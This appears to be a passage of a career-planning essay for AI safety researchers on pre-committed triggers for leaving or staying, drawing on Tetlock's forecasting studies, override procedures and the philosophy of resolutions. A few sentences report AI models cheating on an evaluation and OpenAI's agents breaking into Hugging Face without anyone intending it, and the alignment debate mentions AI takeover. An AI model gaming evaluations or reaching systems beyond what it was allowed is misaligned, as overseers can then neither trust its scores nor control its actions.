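|---|---|---|
| Prescribed | 50% | 94% |
| Average fox | 62% | 88% |
| Average hedgehog | 74% | 91% |

Foxes discounted good and bad news about equally, whereas hedgehogs accepted most of the good news and little of the bad. If the expert makes one right forecast and one wrong one, the two should cancel out and leave her at 80%. A fox would end at about 76% and a hedgehog at about 88%. Hedgehogs can therefore become more certain of a view when the evidence for it is no stronger overall. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs even became more confident after a wrong forecast.

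### Were the foxes too slow?

The prescribed shift is only as accurate as the numbers the expert supplied, and Tetlock found that experts were badly overconfident. He told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. If the expert in the example should have said 70% and 30% instead of 80% and 20%, her wrong forecast should have lowered her confidence only to 63%, and a right one should have raised it to 90%. The average fox would have ended at 62% and 88%. So foxes may have been close to the right answer, whether or not they knew they were correcting for their overconfidence.

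No similar correction works for the hedgehogs. If their forecasts were too bold to count for much when they failed, they shouldn't have counted for much when they succeeded either.

Tetlock also found that experts almost always calculated the odds as though their own view were certain. The expert in the example would then put the overall chance of the event at 80%, when it should be 68% (80% of 80% plus 20% of 20%). Somebody writing a trigger can easily make the same mistake, because they have thought least about how likely an observation would be if they were wrong. They could ask somebody who holds the opposing view to estimate that chance.

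### The researcher who isn't convinced

The researcher in the earlier examples had a credence of 50% that her problem was pressing, and would leave if it fell below 24%. An outside team's failure to find dangerous behaviour should have lowered it to 20%. If she responds like the average fox, it will fall only to 32%, and if she responds like the average hedgehog, only to 44%, so she will stay in both cases.

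To get below 24%, a fox starting from 50% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 16, instead of 3.2. For the hedgehog, no single result would be enough, because even proof that the problem was not pressing would only bring her down to about 40%. (Real people presumably respond better to proof than these averages imply.)

This is a strong reason to tie a trigger to an observation rather than a credence. If the researcher has written "I leave if the team finds nothing", she doesn't have to feel convinced when the report comes out. But with her credence at 32%, she will still believe that safety work is worth 3.2 units a year and leaving is worth 2.4. The trigger will look like a mistake, and she will follow it only if she trusts her earlier calculation more than her present impression.

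She may also be right to hesitate. If she shades her estimates for the team's test from 80% and 20% to 70% and 30%, to allow for overconfidence, the null result brings her down only to 30%, which doesn't justify leaving. She should check for this before she adopts the trigger. If slightly less confident numbers would stop the trigger from working, she needs a better test. If the test's chances were 90% and 10%, a null result would still bring her down to 20% after she shaded them to 80% and 20%.

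She should keep the original numbers, too. Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes. Someone who thinks they more or less predicted a result won't see any reason to change their mind.

### Seven defences

LeCompte lists seven ways in which experts defended their failed forecasts. The right-hand column below is an invented example with a different trigger. A researcher has decided to leave AI safety if no AI system can run her team's experiments unaided by the end of 2027. The date has passed, no system can do this, and she would like to stay.

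| Defence | What the researcher might say |
|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "I was assuming that companies would let us use their best models." |
| An outside shock interfered | "A chip embargo held everybody up." |
| It was a close call | "The last model ran nine experiments out of ten." |
| Only the timing was off | "It will happen in 2029." |
| The future is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast AI anyway." |
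| It was the right mistake | "It was better to worry too much than too little." |
| It was bad luck | "I always said it might not happen." |

Suppose she had given such a system an 80% chance of arriving by 2027 if the problem was pressing, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The first figure leaves a 20% chance that the system will be late even if the problem is pressing. That 20% already includes ordinary delays and bad luck, so she counts them twice if she also uses them to excuse the system's absence. If she had thought a two-year delay was quite likely, she should have said something like 50% instead of 80%. The system's absence would then have had a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, and she would have seen that the trigger was too weak to use.

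The embargo could be a fair defence. Suppose it reduces the chance that the system appears from 80% to 30% if the problem is pressing, and from 20% to 10% if it isn't. The system's absence then has a ratio of about 1.3, so she has learned very little. The defence works because the embargo is a public event that would have delayed the system whether or not the problem was pressing. If she can foresee such an event, she should write it into the resolution criteria.

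A complaint that the test was flawed is harder to judge. The economist John Cochrane suggested that hedgehogs might be good at conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will follow if a government adopts a certain policy. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner call this a reasonable hypothesis but doubt it. It is difficult to test, partly because governments rarely enact exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind. If a government enacts a similar policy and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can always insist that the condition was not met. The researcher's assumption about access to the best models has the same weakness unless she wrote it down.

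Tetlock tested the close-call defence by giving experts partial credit for near misses. This helped hedgehogs more, because they had more misses, but only implausibly generous credit closed the gap with foxes. Experts also seldom allowed the same excuse for rivals whose forecasts had failed. The researcher can therefore check her own excuse by asking whether she would accept it from someone who wanted the opposite result.

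The same standard should apply to successes. The AI systems that fulfilled Yudkowsky's olympiad forecast solved five of six problems. If they had solved four, his supporters might have called the forecast a near miss. Anyone who would have accepted that should regard the real result as a narrow win.

Defending a view about AI by claiming that nobody can forecast AI weakens that view at least as much as it weakens the opposing one. Collins notes that experts who began the study confident of their abilities sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting by the end. A researcher who adopts that scepticism should also be less sure that her own problem is pressing.

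"It was the right mistake" can be a good argument. Gardner and Tetlock accept that a few spectacular successes may be worth many false alarms, and call this a value judgment. The engineer who needed three years of training did best with a sign that was wrong 60% of the time, but his calculation already allowed for the harm of false alarms. The researcher allowed for the harm of leaving by mistake when she set her threshold at 24%, so she can't use that harm again as a reason to ignore the result.

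### When open minds do worse

All this favours foxes, but they did worse than other experts in one of Tetlock's exercises. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, he asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. He then divided the possibilities into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, and asked for the probability of each. The experts' probabilities added up to 1 for the simple question, as they should, but to 1.58 on average for the scenarios. The foxes' scenario probabilities added up to 2.09.

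Each scenario seemed more likely once people had imagined it in detail, and foxes found more of the scenarios plausible. When the experts had to adjust their probabilities to add up to 1, the foxes did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

Drawing up triggers is a similar exercise. Somebody who spends a weekend imagining ten ways AI could become dangerous may become more worried without having learned anything. They can guard against this by first writing down the overall probability that AI becomes dangerous. If the ten scenarios can't happen together, their probabilities should add up to no more than that figure. If they add up to more, the person should lower them before raising the total.

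Other people's judgment can also help, even when those people are stubborn. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, compared with about 70% for foxes, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors were in different directions. A researcher who suspects she is a hedgehog could ask several colleagues with different views how far a result should move someone with her starting credence, and average their answers. This would work badly if they all shared the same big idea, as colleagues at a small organisation often do.

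### Forecasters and AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute found that both the superforecasters and the domain experts in its 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on four tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU covers many academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

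| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, somebody who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four largely reflect the same improvement in language models, so the right ratio is probably much closer to 4 to 1. The experts may also just expect technology in general to move fast. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

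Some superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of mathematics olympiad gold weren't worried about extinction because they thought powerful AI was a long way off, and they now have more reason to worry. The medal changes little for those who thought it would be very hard to kill everybody, as many sceptics in a later Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) project did. Across the tournament, FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so outsiders can't use the scores to decide whose risk estimate to trust.

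The participants had also had four months to persuade one another, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less so if people look for confirmation when they are unlikely to face embarrassing feedback. Consistent with the second explanation, those most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. FRI's smaller eight-week project had much the same result.

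That shows resistance to arguments, but people might respond better to events. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a hint that they do. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts in their 2022 forecasts about AI tests, but were less sceptical on this question. They seem to have learned from their mistakes, though the questions were different and the panels may have been too.

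Their longer forecasts are more cautious. The median superforecaster gave 2047 as the year for AGI, if it arrives this century. The experts' forecasts for METR's test are also somewhat inconsistent. They expected the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time to rise from 1.5 hours in spring 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At that pace it would pass eight hours in the second half of 2027, about three years before the date they gave. They may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, and medians from separate questions needn't be consistent. But one would also expect this mismatch if people revised the forecasts they would soon have to compare with results and left the distant ones mostly alone.

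Some people have repeatedly changed their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks published forecasts, which mostly moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. People who publish forecasts may be unusually willing to revise them, so this doesn't show that most researchers would.

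Those reversals would be awkward for anyone whose trigger for starting was a respected forecaster's date. The trigger might have been met in 2024, looked like a mistake in 2025 and been met again in 2026. Separate thresholds for entering and leaving would prevent some of these moves, as would using regularly scheduled forecasts instead of reacting to each announcement. The group behind the AI Futures Model, for example, intends to update its forecasts regularly, and *Q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026) reports timelines only slightly shorter than before.

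### From beliefs to jobs

Tetlock's experts had little at stake. Collins points out that they were filling in a survey, probably answered many questions off the top of their heads, and faced no public shame if they were wrong. A researcher who sees the evidence she said would make her stop her work may have to give up her income and her colleagues. She has more reason than the experts did to think carefully about that evidence, but also more reason to find fault with it. The motive to find fault will probably matter more, since she can use careful thought just as well to construct an excuse.

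Her evidence will also usually be less clear. An election has a winner, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated cheating. If experts could dispute what an election meant, researchers will find it easier to dispute a result like that. So the 59% and 19% are probably too optimistic as guides to career decisions, though they come from political experts and may differ for other groups.

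Even a researcher who accepts the result can put off resigning. An investor can tell a broker to sell a share automatically when it falls to a certain price, which is safer than asking for a phone call and deciding then. Nobody can resign on the researcher's behalf, but she can make leaving the default, for instance by taking a fixed-term contract that ends soon after the outside team reports. To stay, she would then have to ask and explain why.

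How much trouble this is worth depends on how likely she is to follow the trigger without it. The team's test was worth 2 units to her over ten years, assuming she was certain to act on it. If she has only a 50% chance of resigning from a permanent job, the test is worth 1 unit. If a fixed-term contract raises her chance of leaving to 90%, the test is worth 1.8 units. The contract is worth the difference of 0.8 units, or about two months of her work at her present credence. That might justify an awkward conversation with her manager, but not a large pay cut or a serious risk of losing the job if the team does find something.

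A smaller step is to apply for other jobs before the report comes out. If she has an offer when the evidence she specified arrives, she can compare her current job with a specific alternative, and she has to decide by the new employer's deadline.

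## Evidence that no trigger foresaw

A fixed-term contract would end the researcher's work on schedule even if something she had never considered had just made that work twice as valuable. Her trigger protects her from biased judgement on the day, but it covers only what she imagined when she wrote it. Shlegeris admitted in 2019 that he couldn't name the evidence for some entries on his list. Russell's *‘Goals Should Come With a Warning’* reports that Annie Duke, who recommends kill criteria, says nobody can imagine every factor that would affect a decision to quit, so people have to keep checking their criteria and setting new ones.

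### When overriding a rule helps

An *override* is a decision to not do what a trigger prescribes when it fires, or to act when none has fired. In an invented example, a researcher faces 100 situations. She could handle each by following a rule, by using her judgement freely, or by following the rule unless she completes a fixed procedure for overriding it.

| Method | Rule's errors corrected | Rule's successes spoiled | Wrong in total |
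|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 |
| Free judgement | 13 of 20 | 28 of 80 | 35 |
| Override procedure | 12 of 20 | 7 of 80 | 15 |

With free judgement, she corrects one more of the rule's errors than she does with the procedure, but she spoils four times as many of the rule's successes. The procedure therefore helps mainly by making overrides difficult. It might require her to write down a reason, wait two weeks and convince a colleague. With a stricter procedure that corrected 6 errors and spoiled 1 success, she would also be wrong 15 times, and she would have to go through it 7 times instead of 19.

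The procedure would do worse than the rule if it spoiled more than 12 successes, or if a spoiled success did more than about 1.7 times (12 divided by 7) as much harm as an uncorrected error. The second could easily happen if a mistaken override meant staying at a dangerous company and mistakenly following the rule meant only an unnecessary job search. Having no rule would be best if her free judgement were wrong fewer than 15 times.

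A better rule can also make overrides harmful. The procedure corrects 60% of the rule's errors and spoils just under 9% of its successes. If the rule were wrong in only 10 situations out of 100, the procedure would correct 6 errors and spoil about 8 successes, so she should never override. Overriding breaks even when the rule is wrong about 13% of the time. Someone who has worded a trigger carefully should therefore be stricter about exceptions to it.

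Nobody knows these numbers for their own career, because only a few triggers will ever fire. A group of colleagues could learn more by keeping a shared record of their overrides and judging each one a year or two later. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides were right, as 12 of 19 were in the example.

### Limiting discretion on one side

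Economists have studied the same trade-off in saving. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider a person who will learn only later how much she needs to spend, so she wants to keep her options open. She also knows she will be tempted to spend too much, so she wants to rule some options out. Nobody else can observe her need, so she can't write a contract that depends on it. She can only decide beforehand which combinations of spending and saving to allow herself.

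Call her need θ, and let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives the future once she feels the temptation. With a need of θ, she then spends as much as she would have wanted beforehand for a need of θ/β. If her need is moderate, this is at least an amount that some larger need could justify. If her need is close to the highest possible, she wants to spend more than any need could justify, and freedom is worth nothing to her there. Under the paper's conditions, the best arrangement is a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom to save more. The minimum starts to bind at the need θp for which

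θp/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θp].

The right-hand side is the average need in all the cases where the minimum binds, so the limit allows the amount of spending that suits those cases on average.

The same formula gives the best time limit for a research project, if the harm from stopping at the wrong time grows with the square of the error. Suppose a researcher's projects deserve between 6 and 18 months, with every length equally likely, but once involved she wants to spend 25% longer on each than it deserves. Then β is 0.8 and the best limit is 15 months. It binds on projects that deserve 12 months or more, which deserve 15 months on average. She can still stop any project earlier. If she wanted to spend twice as long on each project as it deserved, the best limit would be 12 months. Every project would run up to that limit, so she would have no useful discretion left.

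So someone biased towards carrying on should be free to stop before her trigger fires, but continuing afterwards should be very hard. This bias may be the more common one, since 80,000 Hours' *Planning to adapt* says that people often overestimate the downsides of changing career paths and underestimate the benefits. Someone who tends to give up after a bad week needs the opposite arrangement, a minimum period that she is free to extend. The result doesn't help someone who doesn't know which bias she has.

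The result has other limits. If the chance of greater needs falls off too steeply, it can be better to forbid some choices in the middle of the range as well. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrects two of the published results and shows that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", which means allowing a choice only if the person also wastes something on purpose. A researcher might, for instance, let herself extend a project only if she gives up her holiday.

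The formula's most important assumption for unforeseen evidence is that she knows the greatest need that could arise. Amador and colleagues note that if there is no maximum, complete freedom may be best. This happens when extreme needs are common enough that, for any level of need, the average of all needs at or above it exceeds her biased request at that level. Any limit would then be too tight for the cases it affected. A 15-month limit would be a serious mistake for a project that turned out to deserve ten years. Halac and Yared, who study limits on government deficits, similarly note that a constitution can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock, so some discretion may be best. The researcher has the same reason to keep an override that lets her continue, though she should make it difficult to use.

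### Do helpful chatbots count against the case for worry?

People working on AI safety have already seen surprising evidence that nobody had agreed in advance how to interpret. By 2023, language models such as GPT-4 usually did what people meant when they gave instructions in plain English. The forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that this should make people more hopeful about alignment.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separates three tasks: getting an AI system to understand what people value, specifying those values, and getting the system to care about them. Specifying values here means having something people can consult that reliably distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. He agrees that researchers at MIRI never doubted that a powerful AI would understand human values. But he argues that they expected the other two tasks to be hard,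 and that GPT-4 had made specification look much easier.

Barnett has good evidence for this reading. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a building but forgets to ask that she get out unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described Mickey Mouse ordering an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom flooding the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. GPT-4 doesn't treat instructions like that, and gives sensible answers to most ethical questions. Barnett claims only that one supposed obstacle has turned out to be smaller, not that GPT-4 cares about people or that alignment is solved.

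The best reply is that this obstacle was never the main one. Soares has said that the "lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at any goal at all. MIRI warned in its 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett himself quotes, that a system able to work out its makers' intentions might still not adopt them. Similarly, people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Soares still compared AI with human evolution when he was asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope.

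People who expected a catastrophe had also expected weaker systems to behave well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2014 that AI might become safer as it became smarter, until it was smart enough to be dangerous. On that view, GPT-4 was about as likely to be helpful whether alignment is easy or hard, so its helpfulness is weak evidence either way. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that training away misbehaviour people can easily detect is the easiest version of the problem, and that little evidence so far rules out the problem being as difficult as the Apollo programme.

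Optimists answer that researchers may never have to solve the hardest version by themselves. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. *Alignment is not solved* argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, which should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. If that is right, models that do what researchers mean are useful for this research as well as reassuring. But the plan depends on the model doing the research honestly, and the two sides disagree about whether it would.

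Much of the dispute is about how hard people had expected specification to be. Suppose alignment requires people to specify values and then make an AI care about them, and someone in 2015 gave the second step a 20% chance of success. If they gave specification a 50% chance, their overall chance was 10%, and learning that specification was easy should have doubled it to 20%. If they gave specification a 95% chance, the same news should have raised their overall chance only from 19% to 20%. Barnett was addressing people who sounded as if they had expected specification to be a large obstacle, but many of them remembered expecting it to be a small one.

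Nobody had written such numbers down, so nobody could check. The essays and talks were public, unlike most private triggers, but they described dangers without saying what a general AI that followed instructions would be evidence of. A year later, one reviewer called Barnett's post "extremely important but not well executed" and thought the discussion had made essentially no progress. Barnett agreed he had been careless with his wording. Another reviewer thought Barnett was right and that his critics had become defensive, because people in middle age easily forget having changed their minds.

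Barnett seems right that prominent people presented specification as a serious difficulty, and anyone who believed them should have become somewhat more hopeful. His critics also seem right that good behaviour in 2023 was weak evidence about much more powerful systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the main book arguing for doom offers little evidence for it. But if both sides predict the same behaviour until AI becomes powerful enough to take over, that behaviour can't confirm the optimists' view either.

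Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science, and that this had changed some of their models of AI. It would have been hard to write a trigger for this in 2015. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Someone who believed that would have had no reason to plan for years in which AI could understand English but couldn't control Earth's destiny.

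The evidence has since become more mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives one person's impression that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which no one at OpenAI had intended. If the two sides want the next event of that kind to settle more than GPT-4 did, each needs to say in advance how likely it thinks such an event is.

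### How scientists depart from a plan

The standard way to handle this problem in science is *preregistration*. Before researchers see their data, they file a dated plan that states their hypothesis, how much data they will collect and how they will analyse it. This makes it harder to try twenty analyses and report only the one that worked.

The researchers can change the planned analysis if an instrument breaks or the data violate one of its assumptions. They are supposed to report and explain the change and, where possible, also give the result of the original analysis. They can also follow up an unexpected pattern, but they should label that work exploratory, because data that suggested an idea can't also serve as an independent test of it. The main weakness is enforcement, since few readers compare the paper with the plan to check whether the researchers reported every change.

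Someone who overrides a trigger could keep the same kind of record. She would write down what the trigger prescribed, what she did instead, what she had learned that the trigger left out, and when she learned it. A reason that occurred to her only after the trigger fired would count as exploratory, so she would have to name a later observation that could test it. The comparison is limited because a paper can include both analyses, but a person can't both leave a job and stay in it, and she may lose a year before she finds out that her override was a mistake.

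### When to stop a clinical trial

Doctors running a large trial also have to act before all the evidence is in. If a new drug is clearly saving lives, it is wrong to keep giving half the patients a placebo. But checking the results repeatedly makes false positives more likely. If a drug does nothing, and researchers test for an effect at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points, they will wrongly find one about 14% of the time. Researchers therefore set the thresholds for stopping in advance, and usually require much stronger evidence at the early checks than at the final one.

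A *data monitoring committee*, whose members don't run the trial or profit from the drug, sees the results as they come in and recommends whether to continue. Committees generally treat the boundaries as guidelines. A boundary usually covers a single outcome, such as deaths, while the committee also has to consider side effects, missing data, results from other trials, and whether the evidence would persuade doctors to change what they prescribe. The results might cross the boundary in the same week that another trial finds the drug damages the liver. Nobody could have written a formula for every such combination, so the trial relies on people who can judge the evidence and have little reason to want a particular answer.

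This is also the main advantage over preregistration, where the scientists who want a result decide for themselves when to depart from the plan. A researcher with a private trigger is in an even weaker position, because she has no committee or readers unless she arranges for them.

Trials that stop early also tend to exaggerate how well a treatment works, because a lucky run of results makes stopping more likely. Suppose a drug saves 10 lives per thousand patients, the estimate halfway through the trial has a standard error of about 7, and the committee stops the trial if that estimate reaches 20. About 8% of such trials would stop early, and their average estimate would be about 23 lives, more than twice the true figure.

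A researcher who moves to a new field as soon as a pilot project does brilliantly should expect later projects to go less well, because the pilot probably benefited from luck. If she started with an honest credence and updated it by the right likelihood ratio, her credence already allows for that luck, but she shouldn't plan the next three years around the pilot's raw result.

### Three ways to catch a surprise

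The simplest protection is to set a date to review the plan. According to 80,000 Hours, the most important question at a review is what a person has learned since they last made a plan, and whether that suggests any changes. Someone who has learned nothing significant can probably carry on. Those with more time can ask what plan they would make if they were starting afresh, which helps them notice a surprise that doesn't fit anywhere in the old plan.

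The drawback of annual reviews is that six months pass on average before anyone considers what an unforeseen event means. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such an event happens to the researcher once every two years, each month of delay loses 0.2 units of good, and a thorough review takes a week of work, worth about 0.1 units.

| Interval between reviews | Lost to reviewing, per year | Lost to delay, per year | Total |
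|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 12 months | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 6 months | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 months | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

The best interval between reviews is about five months, and it would halve if surprises came four times as often. For people who work on AI, that favours the short end of the 6 to 24 months that 80,000 Hours recommends. Frequent reviews give a discouraged person more chances to quit for a bad reason, a disadvantage the table leaves out.

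A general trigger can catch some surprises sooner. The researcher could resolve to hold a review within two weeks of any important event she had given less than a 5% chance. This rule would have prompted a review by the median superforecaster in FRI's 2022 tournament when AI reached olympiad gold, and probably at MIRI over GPT-3 or GPT-4. A review at MIRI wouldn't have settled what the models meant for alignment, but it would have put a dated answer on record for people to argue about later.

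To use this trigger, she needs a list of forecasts. Without one, she has to guess what probability she would have given an event, and Tetlock's experts remembered giving events higher probabilities than they actually had. If nobody thought to list an event, she could ask a friend whether it would have astonished her a year ago. She also has to define "important", perhaps as anything that could change whether her problem is pressing or how much her work helps.

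This trigger will fire often. If she lists 30 independent events for the coming year and correctly gives each a 4% chance, there is about a 71% chance that at least one will happen. If she is as overconfident as Tetlock's experts were, the trigger will fire even more often. It should therefore lead to a review, never a resignation, and a shorter list is better.

Her other option is an outside judge who must approve any override. Suppose the judge considers the 19 overrides in the first example and approves 10 of the 12 good ones and 2 of the 7 bad ones. The researcher would then be wrong 12 times instead of 15. But if the judge approved only 6 of the good ones and 4 of the bad ones, she would be wrong 18 times, and would do better without the judge. A strict judge helps only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones.

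It is hard for someone working on AI to find a good judge of evidence she didn't foresee. Colleagues understand the work but may share her biases or want her to stay, while people outside the field may not see why a surprise matters. If she works at an AI company, she may not be able to tell an outsider what happened. And if a new discovery makes her think she should leave within days, the judge may be too slow.

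She can save the judge's time by asking for approval only for overrides that favour her bias. If she tends to carry on too long, her rule might let her stop early on her own judgement. To continue after a stop trigger has fired, she would need to name something the trigger left out, persuade the judge she chose beforehand, and accept a new end date within three months.

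## The risks of reconsidering a trigger

Reconsidering a trigger means asking whether it should exist at all or have a different threshold, whereas an override makes an exception and leaves the trigger in force. Someone who reconsiders too readily has no real commitment, because she can change the rule whenever it becomes inconvenient, but someone who never reconsiders may give up a career for a rule that no longer makes sense. Philosophers have mostly studied these errors in people trying to drink less, stop smoking or finish a degree, and computer scientists have studied them in simulated agents.

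### What a settled plan is for

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes someone who enjoys wine at dinner but wants to work afterwards. She adopts a rule of one glass because a second would ruin the work. Each night, when somebody offers her the second glass, she would rather drink it, just this once. If it is rational to do what one now values most, it is hard to see how keeping the rule could be rational.

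Bratman argues that people have limited time and attention, so they can't keep deciding everything afresh, and that they arrange other things around what they have already decided. A researcher who has settled on a two-year project can recruit a student and turn down other work, and both choices come into doubt whenever she reopens the question. Bratman therefore thinks people should by default leave their plans alone. If they do reconsider, they should presume that the plan stands unless they distrust the way they made it. They would have little reason, for example, to keep a trigger they wrote in a panic after one bad week.

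This presumption only puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the plan. Bratman says that following a plan despite clearly preferring something else would normally be "policy worship". The wine case is different because the drinker knows she will regret the second glass and be glad if she refuses it. People with career triggers seldom know which choice they will regret. An employee who stays after her company crosses her red line may be glad or sorry, depending on what the company does next.

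Bratman's other argument applies better here. He thinks a general rule usually represents a person's position better than her preference about one occasion does, because the rule organises her conduct over time. If an employee still believes that people should resign when their company breaks its own safety policy, but wants to make an exception this time, she has good reason to be suspicious of the exception.

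### When temptation changes the judgement

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks temptation often works by changing what a person believes. In the moment, she sincerely judges that giving in is best, so being sincere does not protect her. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton (2003) defines a resolution as an intention someone forms to defeat desires she expects to have later. He argues that people keep resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them.

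Reconsidering a resolution means suspending it, even if one ends up keeping it. Holton compares this to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water, and then being unable to hold the water back. He recommends "rehearsal," in which a person reminds herself of the resolution and her reasons for it without suspending it.

Holton's evidence includes Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could have one cookie right away or two if they waited. Children who could see either reward were much worse at waiting. The most successful ones sang, covered their eyes or tried to sleep. Holton suggests that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider. He also relies on studies in which willpower seemed to tire like a muscle. A later attempt to replicate that effect in many laboratories cast doubt on it, as Morton and Paul (2019) point out in *Grit*, but the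 rest of Holton's argument doesn't depend on the effect.

Holton thinks people should abandon some resolutions. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, would be stubborn to continue once the thirst became overwhelming. Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, offers a rule of thumb that people should not reconsider when the prompt is exactly what they made the resolution to guard against. A viewer who limits herself to one episode because she has a deadline tomorrow shouldn't reconsider because of a cliffhanger, since she expected that temptation when she set the limit, but she has good reason to reconsider if she learns that the deadline has moved. Similarly, an employee with a leave trigger shouldn't reconsider it because she is due another batch of shares. News that the company has cancelled the contract she objected to would be a better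 reason.

In a later book, Holton described a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to reconsider doing it. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation will undermine both. If someone who has resolved to avoid doughnuts sees one, she may seem to have a reason to eat it. She can't rationally eat it while intending not to, so she also seems to have a reason to drop that intention. To drop it rationally she must reconsider it, and to do that she must drop her intention not to reconsider. Her apparent reason to eat the doughnut carries over at full strength to each of these steps. Willpower won't reliably help, because she has no more of it for the second intention than for the first. Liberman accepts that people sometimes resist temptation, but denies that the second intention reliably explains why.

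Her own solution is to replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. People can act against a desire without being irrational, so the chain of reasoning no longer holds. The person also has a separate reason for this desire, because she wants to be someone who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, replies that temptation can overwhelm this desire as easily as any other. She adds that carrying out plans well doesn't mean keeping every resolution, since a runner who never departs from her training plan is likely to injure herself or burn out. Bruxvoort thinks the most rational approach is to become the kind of person who isn't tempted, though this only suits someone who has years to do it.

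Sun argues instead that a resolution creates a new reason to act, much as a promise to another person does. This explains why breaking a resolution even once can be a mistake. But a tempted person can underrate this reason too.

Liberman's objection seems right about anyone who relies on resolve alone. It has less force once somebody else is involved, because the temptation that changes an employee's judgement need not affect the judgement of a friend who doesn't get the shares.

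### Grit and stubbornness

People also reconsider because they lose hope of succeeding. Morton and Paul argue that persevering with a difficult aim takes more than willpower, since people often quit when setbacks convince them that further effort won't be enough. They think a person who has committed to an aim can rationally demand stronger evidence before concluding that she will fail.

Morton and Paul give the example of a student choosing a subject. If physics and political science are equally good options, one disastrous grade on an English paper may be enough for her to rule out English. Once she has committed to physics, a single bad exam should not be enough to make her quit. Morton and Paul argue that evidence about distant goals is usually inconclusive, so reasonable people can differ over how much of it they need before changing their minds. Within that range, a person may choose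 a standard that protects her from giving up too soon. An outside observer doesn't need this protection, because his beliefs won't make her stop trying.

A researcher who holds her estimate steady through setbacks should still count them and use them to improve her methods. Suppose she gives her new approach a 40% chance of working, and each failed experiment is 1.5 times as likely if the approach doesn't work as if it does. An observer who starts at 40% and updates every time will put the chance at 31% after one failure, 23% after two, 16% after three and 12% after four. The researcher decides not to change her estimate until the failures together are at least 5 times as likely if the approach doesn't work. She stays at 40% through three failures, then drops to 12% at the fourth. If the approach is worth pursuing only above 25%, the observer would stop after two failures and she would stop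 after four. At three months an experiment, she would spend six more months on the approach. That may be a reasonable way to avoid quitting over an unlucky start.

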